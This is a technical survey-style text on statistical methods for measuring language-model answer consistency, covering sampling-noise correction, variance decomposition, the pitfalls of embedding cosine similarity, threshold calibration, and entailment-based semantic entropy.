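Chatterjee and colleagues wanted an index that would rise when a model gives a larger number of different answers, spreads its responses more evenly among them, gives answers that are less similar in meaning, or varies more in its confidence in one answer. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the index correlated with all four in the intended direction. The correlation with variation in confidence is unsurprising, because the formula directly measures changes in log-probability.

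Calculating POSIX requires the probability of a chosen text after a chosen prompt, which is easy to compute with downloadable weights but often unavailable from commercial services. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the 21 prompts per question in the experiments require 420 comparisons. POSIX can also rise because of the answer's phrasing alone, since a model may be much more likely to write "It's Canberra" after a casual prompt than after a formal one.

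Dividing by length can have the opposite effect. Suppose every token in a 30-token answer is equally probable under both prompts except the city name, which is 100 times less probable under one of them. This answer adds log(100)/30, or 0.15, to the sum, much less than the 0.547 added by the one-token answer that never changed.

### Separating wording from sampling noise

If a model answers "yes" to each of two prompts half the time, single answers to them will agree only half the time, even though the model is equally likely to say "yes" to both. A tester without access to the model's probabilities therefore has to run each prompt many times and compare how often the model answers "yes".

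Caspar Oesterheld, who is studying whether consistency could measure philosophical competence, scores agreement by estimating the squared difference in means. Let X be 1 when the model answers "yes" to the first wording of a question and 0 when it answers "no", and let Y be the same for the second wording. The expected values E[X] and E[Y] are then the probabilities of "yes" for each wording, and the quantity he estimates is (E[X] − E[Y])².

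The tester runs each wording n times and calculates the averages X̄ and Ȳ. The obvious estimate is (X̄ − Ȳ)², but it is too high on average. Random variation pushes the averages apart in one direction or the other, and squaring makes both directions positive. To find the size of the error, take the rule that the expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. Applied to X̄ − Ȳ, this gives:

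E[(X̄ − Ȳ)²] = (E[X] − E[Y])² + Var(X̄ − Ȳ)

The runs are independent, so the variances of the two averages add up, and the variance of an average of n runs is the variance of one run divided by n:

Var(X̄ − Ȳ) = (Var X + Var Y) / n

Subtracting this term from (X̄ − Ȳ)² removes the error. The true variances are unknown, but the tester can estimate them without bias from the runs if each wording has at least two.

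The correction can be large. If a model answers "yes" half the time, the variance of a single answer is 0.25. With 20 runs per wording, the uncorrected estimate of the squared difference averages (0.25 + 0.25)/20 = 0.025 when the true difference is zero. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, so a tester could easily conclude that the wording changes the rate of "yes" answers by 16 percentage points when it has no effect.

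If one wording gets 12 "yes" answers out of 20 and the other gets 8, the uncorrected estimate is 0.04 and the corrected one is about 0.015. If they get 11 and 9, the corrected estimate is about −0.016. Negative estimates are a normal result of the correction, even though the true squared difference cannot be negative. The tester should keep them when averaging over many questions, because replacing them with zero would push the average up again.

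For yes/no answers, the squared difference equals the average repeat agreement of the two wordings minus their cross-prompt agreement. In the example with 12 and 8, two different runs of the same wording match 49.5 percent of the time and runs of different wordings match 48 percent of the time, so the gap is again about 0.015.

The absolute difference |E[X] − E[Y]| would be easier to interpret, but Oesterheld doubts that it has an unbiased estimator. For yes/no answers, it has none. The expected value of anything calculated from a fixed number of runs is a polynomial in the two probabilities of a yes, but the absolute difference is not a polynomial because it has a sharp corner where the probabilities are equal.

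Oesterheld applied the method to scores between 0 and 1 that models gave to written critiques, using 398 slightly reworded versions and 20 to 40 responses per wording, with more responses for models whose scores were noisier. For such scores, the method compares only averages. If a model always gives 0.5 under one wording and gives 0 or 1 with equal probability under another, the squared difference is zero, although users would notice the change.

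*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates sampling noise from the effect of wording in a different way. It measures sampling noise as the standard deviation of ten runs of one wording, and the effect of wording as the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature 0. The wording measure reflects only the model's top choices, as does any result from greedy decoding. The study treats the noise as undefined, not zero, when a model returns fewer than two valid answers, because otherwise a model that always refuses would look perfectly stable.

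### Models that always answer alike

A model that says "yes" to everything has a pairwise agreement of 1, and its entropy, flip rate, ambiguity and squared difference in means are all 0. A judge that scores every critique 0.1 gets the same perfect consistency scores.

Oesterheld encountered a version of this problem when testing randomly assembled prompts. In some prompts, every example critique had a very low score. A model that copied those scores would give low scores to everything and look very consistent. Oesterheld therefore divides the squared difference between the scores of reworded critiques by the variance of the model's scores over the whole dataset. The result measures how much scores change between versions of the same critique relative to how much they change between different critiques.

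Suppose one judge uses most of the scale, so that its scores have a variance of 0.08, and its average squared difference between rewordings is 0.004. A second judge gives nearly everything about 0.1, with a variance of 0.0001 and an average squared difference of 0.00005. The second judge looks 80 times more consistent if we compare only the squared differences. Dividing each by the judge's variance gives 0.05 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second, where lower is better. A judge whose scores never vary gets 0/0, which is undefined.

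Oesterheld admits that this remedy rewards models for raising their variance even when this makes consistency no harder. Suppose a judge gives half the critiques 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and each rewording moves the score by 0.1. The squared difference is 0.01 and the variance is about 0.04, so the ratio is 0.25. Now suppose the judge rounds every score to 0 or 1. No rewording moves a score across 0.5, so the squared difference falls to 0 while the variance rises to 0.25. The ratio is now 0, a perfect score, even though rounding only discarded information.

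The ratio also depends on which questions are in the dataset. If the tester adds obviously terrible critiques, the variance rises and every competent judge looks more consistent. Contrast prompts are a more direct check of consistency.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory extends the comparison of variation within and between questions. Language testers have long used it to measure how much exam marks depend on the rater, the task and the occasion. For a language model, the main sources of variation are usually the question, its wording and the repeat.

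Suppose a model scores two essays from 0 to 10, using two wordings of the same instruction and running each twice:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 8 and 10 | 4 and 6 |
| Essay 2 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

The average of all eight scores is 5, and their variance is 7. This variance has four parts:

- Question: the essays average 7 and 3, each 2 points from 5, so this part is 2² = 4.
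- Wording: the wordings average 6 and 4, each 1 point from 5, so this part is 1.
- Question-by-wording interaction: if the essay and the wording simply added up, the four cells would average 8, 6, 4 and 2. They actually average 9, 5, 3 and 3, which is 1 point off each time, so this part is 1.
- Repeat: every score is 1 point from the average of its cell, so this part is also 1.

Wording 1 raises scores by 2 points on average, but the whole increase comes from essay 1. This interaction between wording and essay is easy to overlook. Unlike an equal increase for every essay, such an interaction can change the essays' ranking.

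Repeating one prompt makes a model look too reliable because, with the wording fixed, the interaction is the same on every run and counts as part of the signal. Repeat reliability is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.83. If the tester wants the ranking to hold under other wordings too, the interaction counts as error and reliability falls to 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. If the exact scores matter, the general effect of wording is also error, and reliability falls to 4/7 = 0.57.

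The split describes only these eight scores. Researchers estimate how new essays and wordings would behave by fitting a statistical model that subtracts from each part the share that noise alone would produce, much as Oesterheld's correction does.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through a larger example with simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Three simulated models score each request five times under each of four wordings. Scores from repeated runs of one model with one wording have a typical reliability of 0.93. When Kishore counts differences between wordings and between models as error, the reliability of a single score drops to 0.74.

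More repeats barely help, because they average out only the repeat noise. Five runs of one configuration raise the figure from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls to one model with four different wordings raise it to 0.84, and four calls split between two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's settings, but new wordings generally help more than repeats because each one brings a new draw of both the wording effect and the repeat noise.

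A test with only one run per prompt can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) marks each answer as right or wrong and splits the variance into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Because it uses single runs, it treats the second part as an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. This bound can be very loose. If a model answered every question correctly with probability 0.8 regardless of wording, almost all the variance would still fall in the second part.

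*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) shows that repeated sampling can cause much more variation than the prompt does. When models generated ideas, the prompt explained 4.2 percent of the variance in the number of ideas and repeated sampling explained 33.7 percent. A test that attributed both to the prompt would have reported about 38 percent. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt explained 36.4 percent and sampling 10.6 percent, so the size of this error depends heavily on what the test measures.

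It also matters whether the variance is of single answers or of an average score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score on MMLU, while differences between questions within subject categories made up 72.2 percent. Rewording may still have changed many individual answers, because when it corrects some answers and spoils others, the changes mostly cancel out in an average over 200 questions.

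The 2.7 percent also depends on which prompts count as paraphrases. Messing left out a fifth prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before the model answered. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7 to 70 percent.

A handful of prompts, even well-chosen ones, is too few to measure the general effect of wording precisely. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between the four wordings was 0.053, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked paraphrases.

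Kishore also made the simulated models reward longer texts more than human raters did, under every wording. Because this bias gave extra points to the same requests each time, it increased the variance between requests and made the scores look more reliable. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the scores with human ratings and checked whether the gap grew with length.

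## Embedding similarity between responses and where it misreads meaning

Exact matching is little use for paragraph-length answers, which rarely match word for word even when they agree. Many testers instead convert each answer into an embedding and measure how close the embeddings are. This can be done with any text, but two answers to the same prompt usually have similar embeddings even when they make different claims.

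### From texts to a score

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token and combines these lists, often by averaging, into one list for the whole text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, turns any text into 3,072 numbers. We can picture these numbers as an arrow in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

The model learns where to point the arrows from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training usually goes through batches of such pairs. For a text a with partner b, it reduces a loss like this one:

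loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, bⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum covers every partner in the batch, including b, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05. The loss falls when a moves closer to b or further from the other partners.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that general-purpose embedding models learn mainly from matching and retrieval tasks, which favor shared topics. If a training batch contains a question about Australia's capital and passages about Canberra, bread and tax law, the model can match the question to the right passage by topic alone. It gets little training in distinguishing "Canberra is the capital" from "Canberra is not the capital" unless the trainers deliberately add such pairs.

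The cosine similarity of two embeddings is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| · |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + …). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 · 5) = 0.96.

Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and testers usually report the mean cosine similarity across the pairs. This mean measures repeat agreement if all the answers come from one prompt, and cross-prompt agreement if each pair compares answers to two different wordings of the prompt.

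### Why baselines can be high

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, because they share a large first number. But if almost every text has a first number close to 10, that number doesn't help tell texts apart. Suppose the average over a large collection of texts is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

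The average subtracted from embeddings must come from many varied texts. Subtracting the average of only two different vectors from each makes them point in opposite directions. Similarly, subtracting the average of one prompt's answers pushes their mean similarity to about zero, whether or not the answers broadly agree.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) cites several earlier warnings about cosine scores. Ethayarajh (2019) found that older language models cluster word representations so closely that even random words have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate the score, and that standardizing the dimensions brings the score closer to human judgments of similarity.

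Steck and colleagues showed in 2024 that cosine can be an unreliable measure of similarity between learned embeddings. One possible cause is scaling. A film recommender might predict a rating by multiplying each of a user's numbers by the matching number for a film and adding the results. Two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing every film's second number by 10 and multiplying every user's second number by 10 moves these films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and raises their cosine to 0.98. Every predicted rating stays the same, so the ratings give no reason to prefer one cosine over the other.

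The training loss above avoids this problem because it uses cosines directly, but it doesn't fix their overall level. Adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so a partner at 0.9 and a stranger at 0.7 give the same loss as a partner at 0.4 and a stranger at 0.2. A score of 0.8 from one embedding model may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another.

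Recent embedding models give unrelated texts low similarity scores. Using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts. Qiu and colleagues got about 0.105 for random pairs with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But consistency tests compare answers to the same question, which have a much higher baseline similarity.

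### *Artificial Hivemind* and its baseline

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied whether language models give everyone the same ideas. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the mean similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The researchers treat this similarity as a fault because a request for a metaphor has no single right answer, though someone testing for consistency would count it as a success.

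A smaller experiment tested the effect of rewording prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. Answers to the same original prompt had a mean similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to its paraphrases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the answers stay fairly consistent when the wording changes.

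Responses can get a higher similarity score because they share an idea or mostly because they share a habit of phrasing. Given five wordings of a request for a metaphor about time, Llama-3.1-8B always compared it to a river, which is a shared idea. Given several wordings of a question about how the internet shaped society, many models used "profound" or "profoundly" in the first sentence, which is mostly a shared habit of phrasing.

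Whether a drop of 0.04 is small depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers from the whole pool score between 0.1 and 0.2, and call this "only a reference for the similarity scale". Random pairs usually answer different prompts, so one answer might describe an imaginary religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than such a pair.

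For a more demanding baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues looked among the answers of 43 of the original models for pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. They first clustered the answer embeddings for 50 prompts and compared answers from different clusters. This method is partly circular because the same embeddings determine both the clusters and the similarity scores. The second method didn't use embeddings. Instead, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer one core idea.

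| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 20% |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is extremely high for unrelated answers but common for answers with different ideas. The score still helps somewhat to distinguish pairs that share an idea from pairs that don't. For pairs labelled by Claude, its median AUROC across prompts was 0.727. AUROC is the chance that a random pair with the same idea scores higher than a random pair with different ideas, and guessing would give 0.5.

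The new baseline makes the paraphrase result look different. Qiu and colleagues use a formula that measures how much of the similarity above a baseline survives a change. They apply it to changes of model, but it can also be used for changes of wording:

share kept = (cross-paraphrase similarity − baseline) / (within-prompt similarity − baseline)

The share is 0.671/0.711, or 94 percent, with the unrelated baseline of 0.11, and 0.081/0.121, or 67 percent, with a baseline of 0.70. The second figure is rough because the 0.70 comes from a different set of prompts and models. Even so, the 0.04 drop could be a third of the similarity beyond what comes from answering the same prompt.

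The re-examination still found some convergence among the models. In the original study's answers, 90.2 percent of the metaphors about time used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the description of two main clusters, rivers and weaving, because only 3.3 percent of the answers mentioned weaving. Even against the stricter baseline, same-prompt pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

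Nobody knows how that compares with people, who also often describe time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers but suspected that a language model had written most of them, so they didn't use the answers as a baseline.

One of their own experiments shows that embeddings can spread out without many new ideas appearing. They asked 15 models to write metaphors as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". The effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but Claude also failed to classify many more of the answers.

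### Exercise plans with a score of 0.95

Exercise prescriptions are a harder test of the method because small details matter. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), a model wrote 20 plans for each of six cases, and the mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.879 to 0.939. For a patient with high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, the mean was 0.895, but one pair of plans scored only 0.771.

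Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, extended the test to three models at temperature 0. Each wrote 20 plans for each of the six cases, for a total of 120 plans per model. GPT-4.1 had the highest mean similarity even though no two of its plans were identical:

| Model | Mean cosine | Unique texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 27.5% |
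| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 70% |

Lee concludes that GPT-4.1 kept its content stable while varying its wording, and that Gemini's score came from repeating text rather than from consistent reasoning. But neither number measures reasoning. Greedy decoding should produce repeated text, and identical responses give a patient the same plan each time.

The clinical classifications are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the intensity of each plan's first four weeks. For the four cases with medical conditions, it labelled GPT-4.1's aerobic exercise as low intensity in 67 of 80 plans, moderate in 12 and unclassifiable in one. With 20 plans per case and only 12 moderate plans in total, at least one patient must have received both low and moderate plans, although GPT-4.1's mean cosine similarity was at least 0.949 in each case. Similarly, 46 of the 80 plans specified three days a week,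 so at least one patient's plans differed in frequency.

Claude's own plans had a lower cosine but more uniform intensity, with 77 of 80 classified as low. This comparison is only suggestive because Lee pools the four cases and Claude both wrote and classified these plans. Gemini's plans for one case, the patient with high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, are a clearer example. Of these 20 plans, 17 had too little information about resistance training for Claude to classify the intensity, while the other three had enough. The mean cosine was still 0.946.

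Safety statements couldn't distinguish the models because nearly every plan included them. All 360 plans mentioned contraindications, and between 94.2 and 99.2 percent of each model's plans contained warnings. Lee recorded only whether a statement was present, so two plans with warnings about different dangers could still count as equally safe.

A high mean can also hide a single odd plan. For a patient with knee osteoarthritis and a risk of falling, Gemini produced only two different texts in 20 runs, with a mean cosine of 0.984 and a standard deviation of 0.048. Identical texts have a cosine of 1. Let f be the share of pairs that differ and d the amount by which their cosine falls short of 1. Then:

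- mean: f · d = 1 − 0.984 = 0.016
- variance: d² · f(1 − f) = 0.048²

The solution is d = 0.16 and f = 0.10, or 19 of the 190 pairs. Gemini must have written one text 19 times and the other once, and the mean alone doesn't show that the two texts have a cosine of only 0.84.

Lee used the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default cuts off text after the first 256 tokens. Unless Lee changed that setting, the scores for longer plans were based only on the text before that point.

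### Contradictions that score high and agreements that score low

*Artificial Hivemind* includes example pairs with their scores. Several of them come from a prompt asking for a short summary about the Nissan R390, a racing car:

| Prompt | How the two answers compare | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan R390 | Same engine but 550 or 600 horsepower | 0.956 |
| Nissan R390 | Same engine, same race, same best result | 0.897 |
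| Nissan R390 | A six-cylinder rally car or a V8 built for Le Mans | 0.855 |
| Metaphor for time | Both a river | 0.689 |
| Metaphor for time | A river or a tapestry | 0.663 |
| Essay on global warming | Both blame greenhouse gases and urge action | 0.677 |
| Essay on global warming | Much the same, but one adds five alternative versions | 0.631 |

The summaries describing a rally car and a Le Mans car also disagree on engine size and horsepower, so at least one is badly wrong. Yet their similarity score is only about 0.04 lower than that of the pair that agrees on everything important. The pair with conflicting horsepower figures scores highest of all. A threshold of 0.8 would accept all three pairs of car summaries and reject both pairs of essays, even though the essays agree.

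The table shows that using a single threshold for all prompts is risky. Jiang and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common such errors are.

The effect of negation is easiest to see with the simplest text vectors, which count how often each word occurs. "The drug is safe during pregnancy" contains six words, and "The drug is not safe during pregnancy" contains the same six plus "not". Their cosine similarity is 6/√(6 · 7), or 0.93. "Pregnant women can take it without risk" shares no words with the first sentence, so the cosine similarity of those two is 0, even though they give the same advice.

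Modern embedding models can represent "pregnant women" and "during pregnancy" as related, so they should handle the paraphrase much better. They can also learn the effect of "not" if their training includes contradictions. The drop in score after a negation varies by embedding model, so a tester needs to measure it for the model in use.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how often embedding similarity fails on factual errors. The experiments cover systems that retrieve documents and then answer from them. A hallucination here is an answer that the documents don't support. Sinha combined embedding similarity with two other scores, one from an entailment model and one that compares individual words, and set a threshold that should flag about 95 percent of hallucinations. The table shows how many correct answers the detector also flagged:

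| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

Embedding similarity alone also flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, as did a detector using the much larger text-embedding-3-large. Both missed a few wrong answers, so the only answers they accepted were wrong. Sinha read 30 HaluEval examples and found that most of the errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, such as attributing a claim to the wrong person. These errors leave the topic and style almost unchanged.

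GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, caught 67 percent of the wrong answers and flagged only 7 percent of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78 percent of correct answers if they caught the same share of wrong ones. The WikiBio figure is much less certain than the others because only about 19 of the dataset's 238 biographies are free of hallucinations.

Sinha compared answers with documents, but the same weakness should affect a consistency test, which compares answers with each other. If one answer attributes a claim to the right person and another to the wrong one, the two will still be nearly identical in topic and style.

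### How well the score matches human ratings

Qiu and colleagues took 90 pairs of answers from the *Artificial Hivemind* data and edited some to vary the form without changing the content. Three people rated each pair from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, and in a second round for similarity in meaning and form separately. The team calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

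Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and 0.140 with those of form, though the second figure wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers used the same embedding model to compare individual sentences and find the best match for each, the correlation with meaning rose to 0.606. Even BLEU, a much older measure that counts shared word sequences, reached 0.538.

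With only 90 pairs, these comparisons are imprecise. An approximate 95 percent interval for the 0.417 runs from 0.23 to 0.57. Still, a whole-text score is unlikely to beat sentence matching by much, because one embedding must represent every claim in the answer.

One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852 but an overall human rating of only 2 out of 5. The raters gave it 3 for meaning and 1 for form, because the answers covered different content and differed greatly in length and layout.

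Across 500 pairs, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.075 with similarity in length and 0.139 with similarity in the use of lists, so differences in length or layout don't usually lower the score by much. This is an advantage for consistency testing, because users may not care whether an answer uses a list. The essay with five alternative versions scored 0.631, but it also contained extra claims about biodiversity and the Paris Agreement, so its content differed as well as its length.

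Whether models appear to be growing more alike can depend on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026 and found that the embedding distance between different models' answers shrank by 10.0 percent over that period, while the distance based on matching sentences grew by 9.6 percent.

### Fixed pass marks

Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, turn similarity scores into a verdict on whether a model is consistent. They asked several models 40 questions about cybersecurity, repeating each question without rewording it. For each pair of answers they calculated cosine similarity, the overlap in vocabulary and two measures of how well the sequences of characters match. The test has three settings:

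| Setting | Cosine and vocabulary overlap | Character sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 60% |

A pair passes if it meets the threshold on a chosen number of the four measures. A question passes if 80 percent of its pairs pass, and a model passes if 80 percent of its questions do. A model can therefore count as consistent when only 64 percent of all its pairs pass, if 80 percent of the pairs pass on 80 percent of the questions and none pass on the rest.

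Every model passed under at least one version of the rule at the low setting, but none passed at the high setting. This is partly because the models' average cosines on the 33 questions with well-known answers ranged from 81.0 to 89.3 percent, all between the medium and high pass marks.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that the small variation in cosine similarity shows relative factual consistency, but they also note that it makes the measure less useful for comparing models. The second reading is safer, because if answers to the same question score about 85 percent whether or not their facts match, the small variation is not evidence of factual consistency. They also don't name an embedding model, and they cite a 1986 work on information retrieval for cosine similarity, so the scores may be based on word counts.

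Two older models, OPT and Bloom, gave identical answers every time and would pass at any setting, but they did worst when other models checked their answers. When asked about the "CIA triad", a security term for confidentiality, integrity and availability, OPT wrote about the Central Intelligence Agency.

### When embedding similarity is useful

Embedding similarity takes very little compute. Comparing 20 answers requires 20 runs of the embedding model, after which the 190 cosines are simple arithmetic. A model that reads both texts together would need 190 runs. The difference is much larger in a study like *Artificial Hivemind*, where 25 models produced 1,250 answers to each prompt, or 780,625 pairs. Sinha's experiments cost less than a dollar of rented computing time.

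The method also detects large changes of topic well. Answers to different prompts score around 0.11 and answers to the same prompt usually score far higher, so a reply about the wrong subject stands out. Sinha's detector separated swapped answers from correct ones with no false alarms. A company could compare a chatbot's answers before and after an update and have someone read the pairs with the lowest similarity. That would catch a billing question that now gets a reply about passwords, but might miss a refund period that changed from 30 days to 14.

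Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant in which the cosine of sentence embeddings was the best automatic measure of how much a set of texts varied in content. People still did better, and the measure became less accurate when differences in form no longer hinted at differences in content. But a modest correlation with human judgment may be good enough for measuring broad variety across thousands of texts.

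### Calibrating the score

Before using a threshold, a tester should find out what scores the embedding model gives to pairs whose relation is known. At least three kinds are necessary:

- **Unrelated pairs** answer different prompts. They show how low the score goes when even the topic differs.
- **Agreeing pairs** answer the same prompt and make the same claims. Some should differ in length, layout and vocabulary.
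- **Contradictory pairs** answer the same prompt but conflict on something important, such as a number, a name or a "not".

Almost any similarity threshold looks good when tested only on unrelated pairs, as *Artificial Hivemind* shows. The crucial comparison is between agreeing and contradictory pairs. If an agreeing pair scores higher than a contradictory one only slightly more than half the time, no threshold will separate them well.

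A tester can choose a similarity threshold by adapting Sinha's method. Suppose the tester has 99 contradictory pairs and wants to accept at most 5 percent of contradictions. The tester sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and accepts only pairs that score above the 95th. A new contradictory pair is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, so its chance of scoring above the 95th is at most 5 in 100. The tester then checks how many agreeing pairs also score above the threshold. If few do, the score doesn't separate agreement from contradiction well enough, and a method that compares individual claims, such as an entailment model or a language-model judge, is a better choice.

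This guarantee holds only if new contradictions resemble the ones used for calibration. Sinha's detector made no false alarms on swapped answers but flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, even though the threshold was set the same way. A tester who calibrates only on crude errors could therefore be badly misled. Some contradictory pairs should come from conflicts in the model's own answers, so someone has to read a sample of those answers.

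The pairs should also cover the prompts the tester cares about. When Claude labelled the ideas for Schaeffer and colleagues, the typical similarity between answers with different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one prompt to 0.81 for another. A threshold of 0.75 would be strict for the first prompt and far too lenient for the second, so different kinds of prompt may need their own thresholds.

Finally, 20 answers yield 190 pairs, but these pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in 19 of them and one strange answer can distort all 19. It is better to take one pair from each of many prompts and to check the threshold on prompts that were not used to choose it. The tester also has to repeat the procedure after switching to another embedding model.

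## Comparing answers with entailment models and language-model judges

An embedding can place "The capital is Canberra" very close to "The capital is Sydney". An entailment model, like the one Faghih and colleagues used to check paraphrases, is better suited to distinguishing them. Under two-way entailment, two answers count as the same only if each entails the other, so "Canberra" and "Canberra, founded in 1913" count as different.

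The test also has to include the question. On its own, "Canberra" is not a statement, so it entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" it makes the same claim as the full sentence. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore joined the question to each answer before passing the two resulting texts to DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two answers counted as matching only if the label was entailment in both directions. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, and the model was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a passage.

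Entailment also comes closer than other automatic scores to what people mean by consistency. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, kept the formula for pairwise agreement but replaced exact matching with several other comparisons. Three people judged whether 903 pairs of answers to paraphrased TruthfulQA questions meant the same. The rank correlations with their judgments were:

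| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 |
| BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of single tokens | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 |
| Shared words | 0.32 |
| Shared names | 0.15 |

These figures come from the answers of one small model, OPT-2.7B. BERTScore varied little across models. GPT-3 scored 92.3 and the tiny OPT-125M scored 90.7, whereas their entailment scores were 42.5 and 26.1.

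### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues used two-way entailment to build semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. It takes four steps:

1. Ask the model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at temperature 1. Suppose it gives ten different texts, seven naming Canberra and three naming Sydney.
2. Group the answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. Each later answer joins a group if it matches that group's first member in both directions, and otherwise starts a new one.
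3. Add up the probabilities of the texts in each group and rescale the sums to total one. If the Canberra texts add up to 0.36 and the Sydney texts to 0.04, the groups get 0.9 and 0.1.
4. Compute −Σ p log₂ p over the groups. Here it is 0.47 bits.

Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore also tested a discrete version that uses each group's share of the answers. It worked about as well as the original. If two groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if all of them named Canberra.

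Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes give the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They explicitly excluded misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers of any kind, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

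Both papers sampled answers to one unchanged prompt, so their scores measure repeat agreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the question. A tester can then measure the effect of wording by subtracting the average entropy within each wording from the entropy of the pooled answers. If one wording always produces "Canberra" and the other always "Sydney", the pooled entropy is 1 bit and the entropy within each wording is 0, so the wording accounts for the whole bit. If both wordings produce each city half the time, both entropies are 1 bit and the wording accounts for none of it.

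### How semantic entropy has held up

The method has spread beyond research on language models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, describes it as ready for use as a clinical safety gate, but recent tests give reasons for caution.

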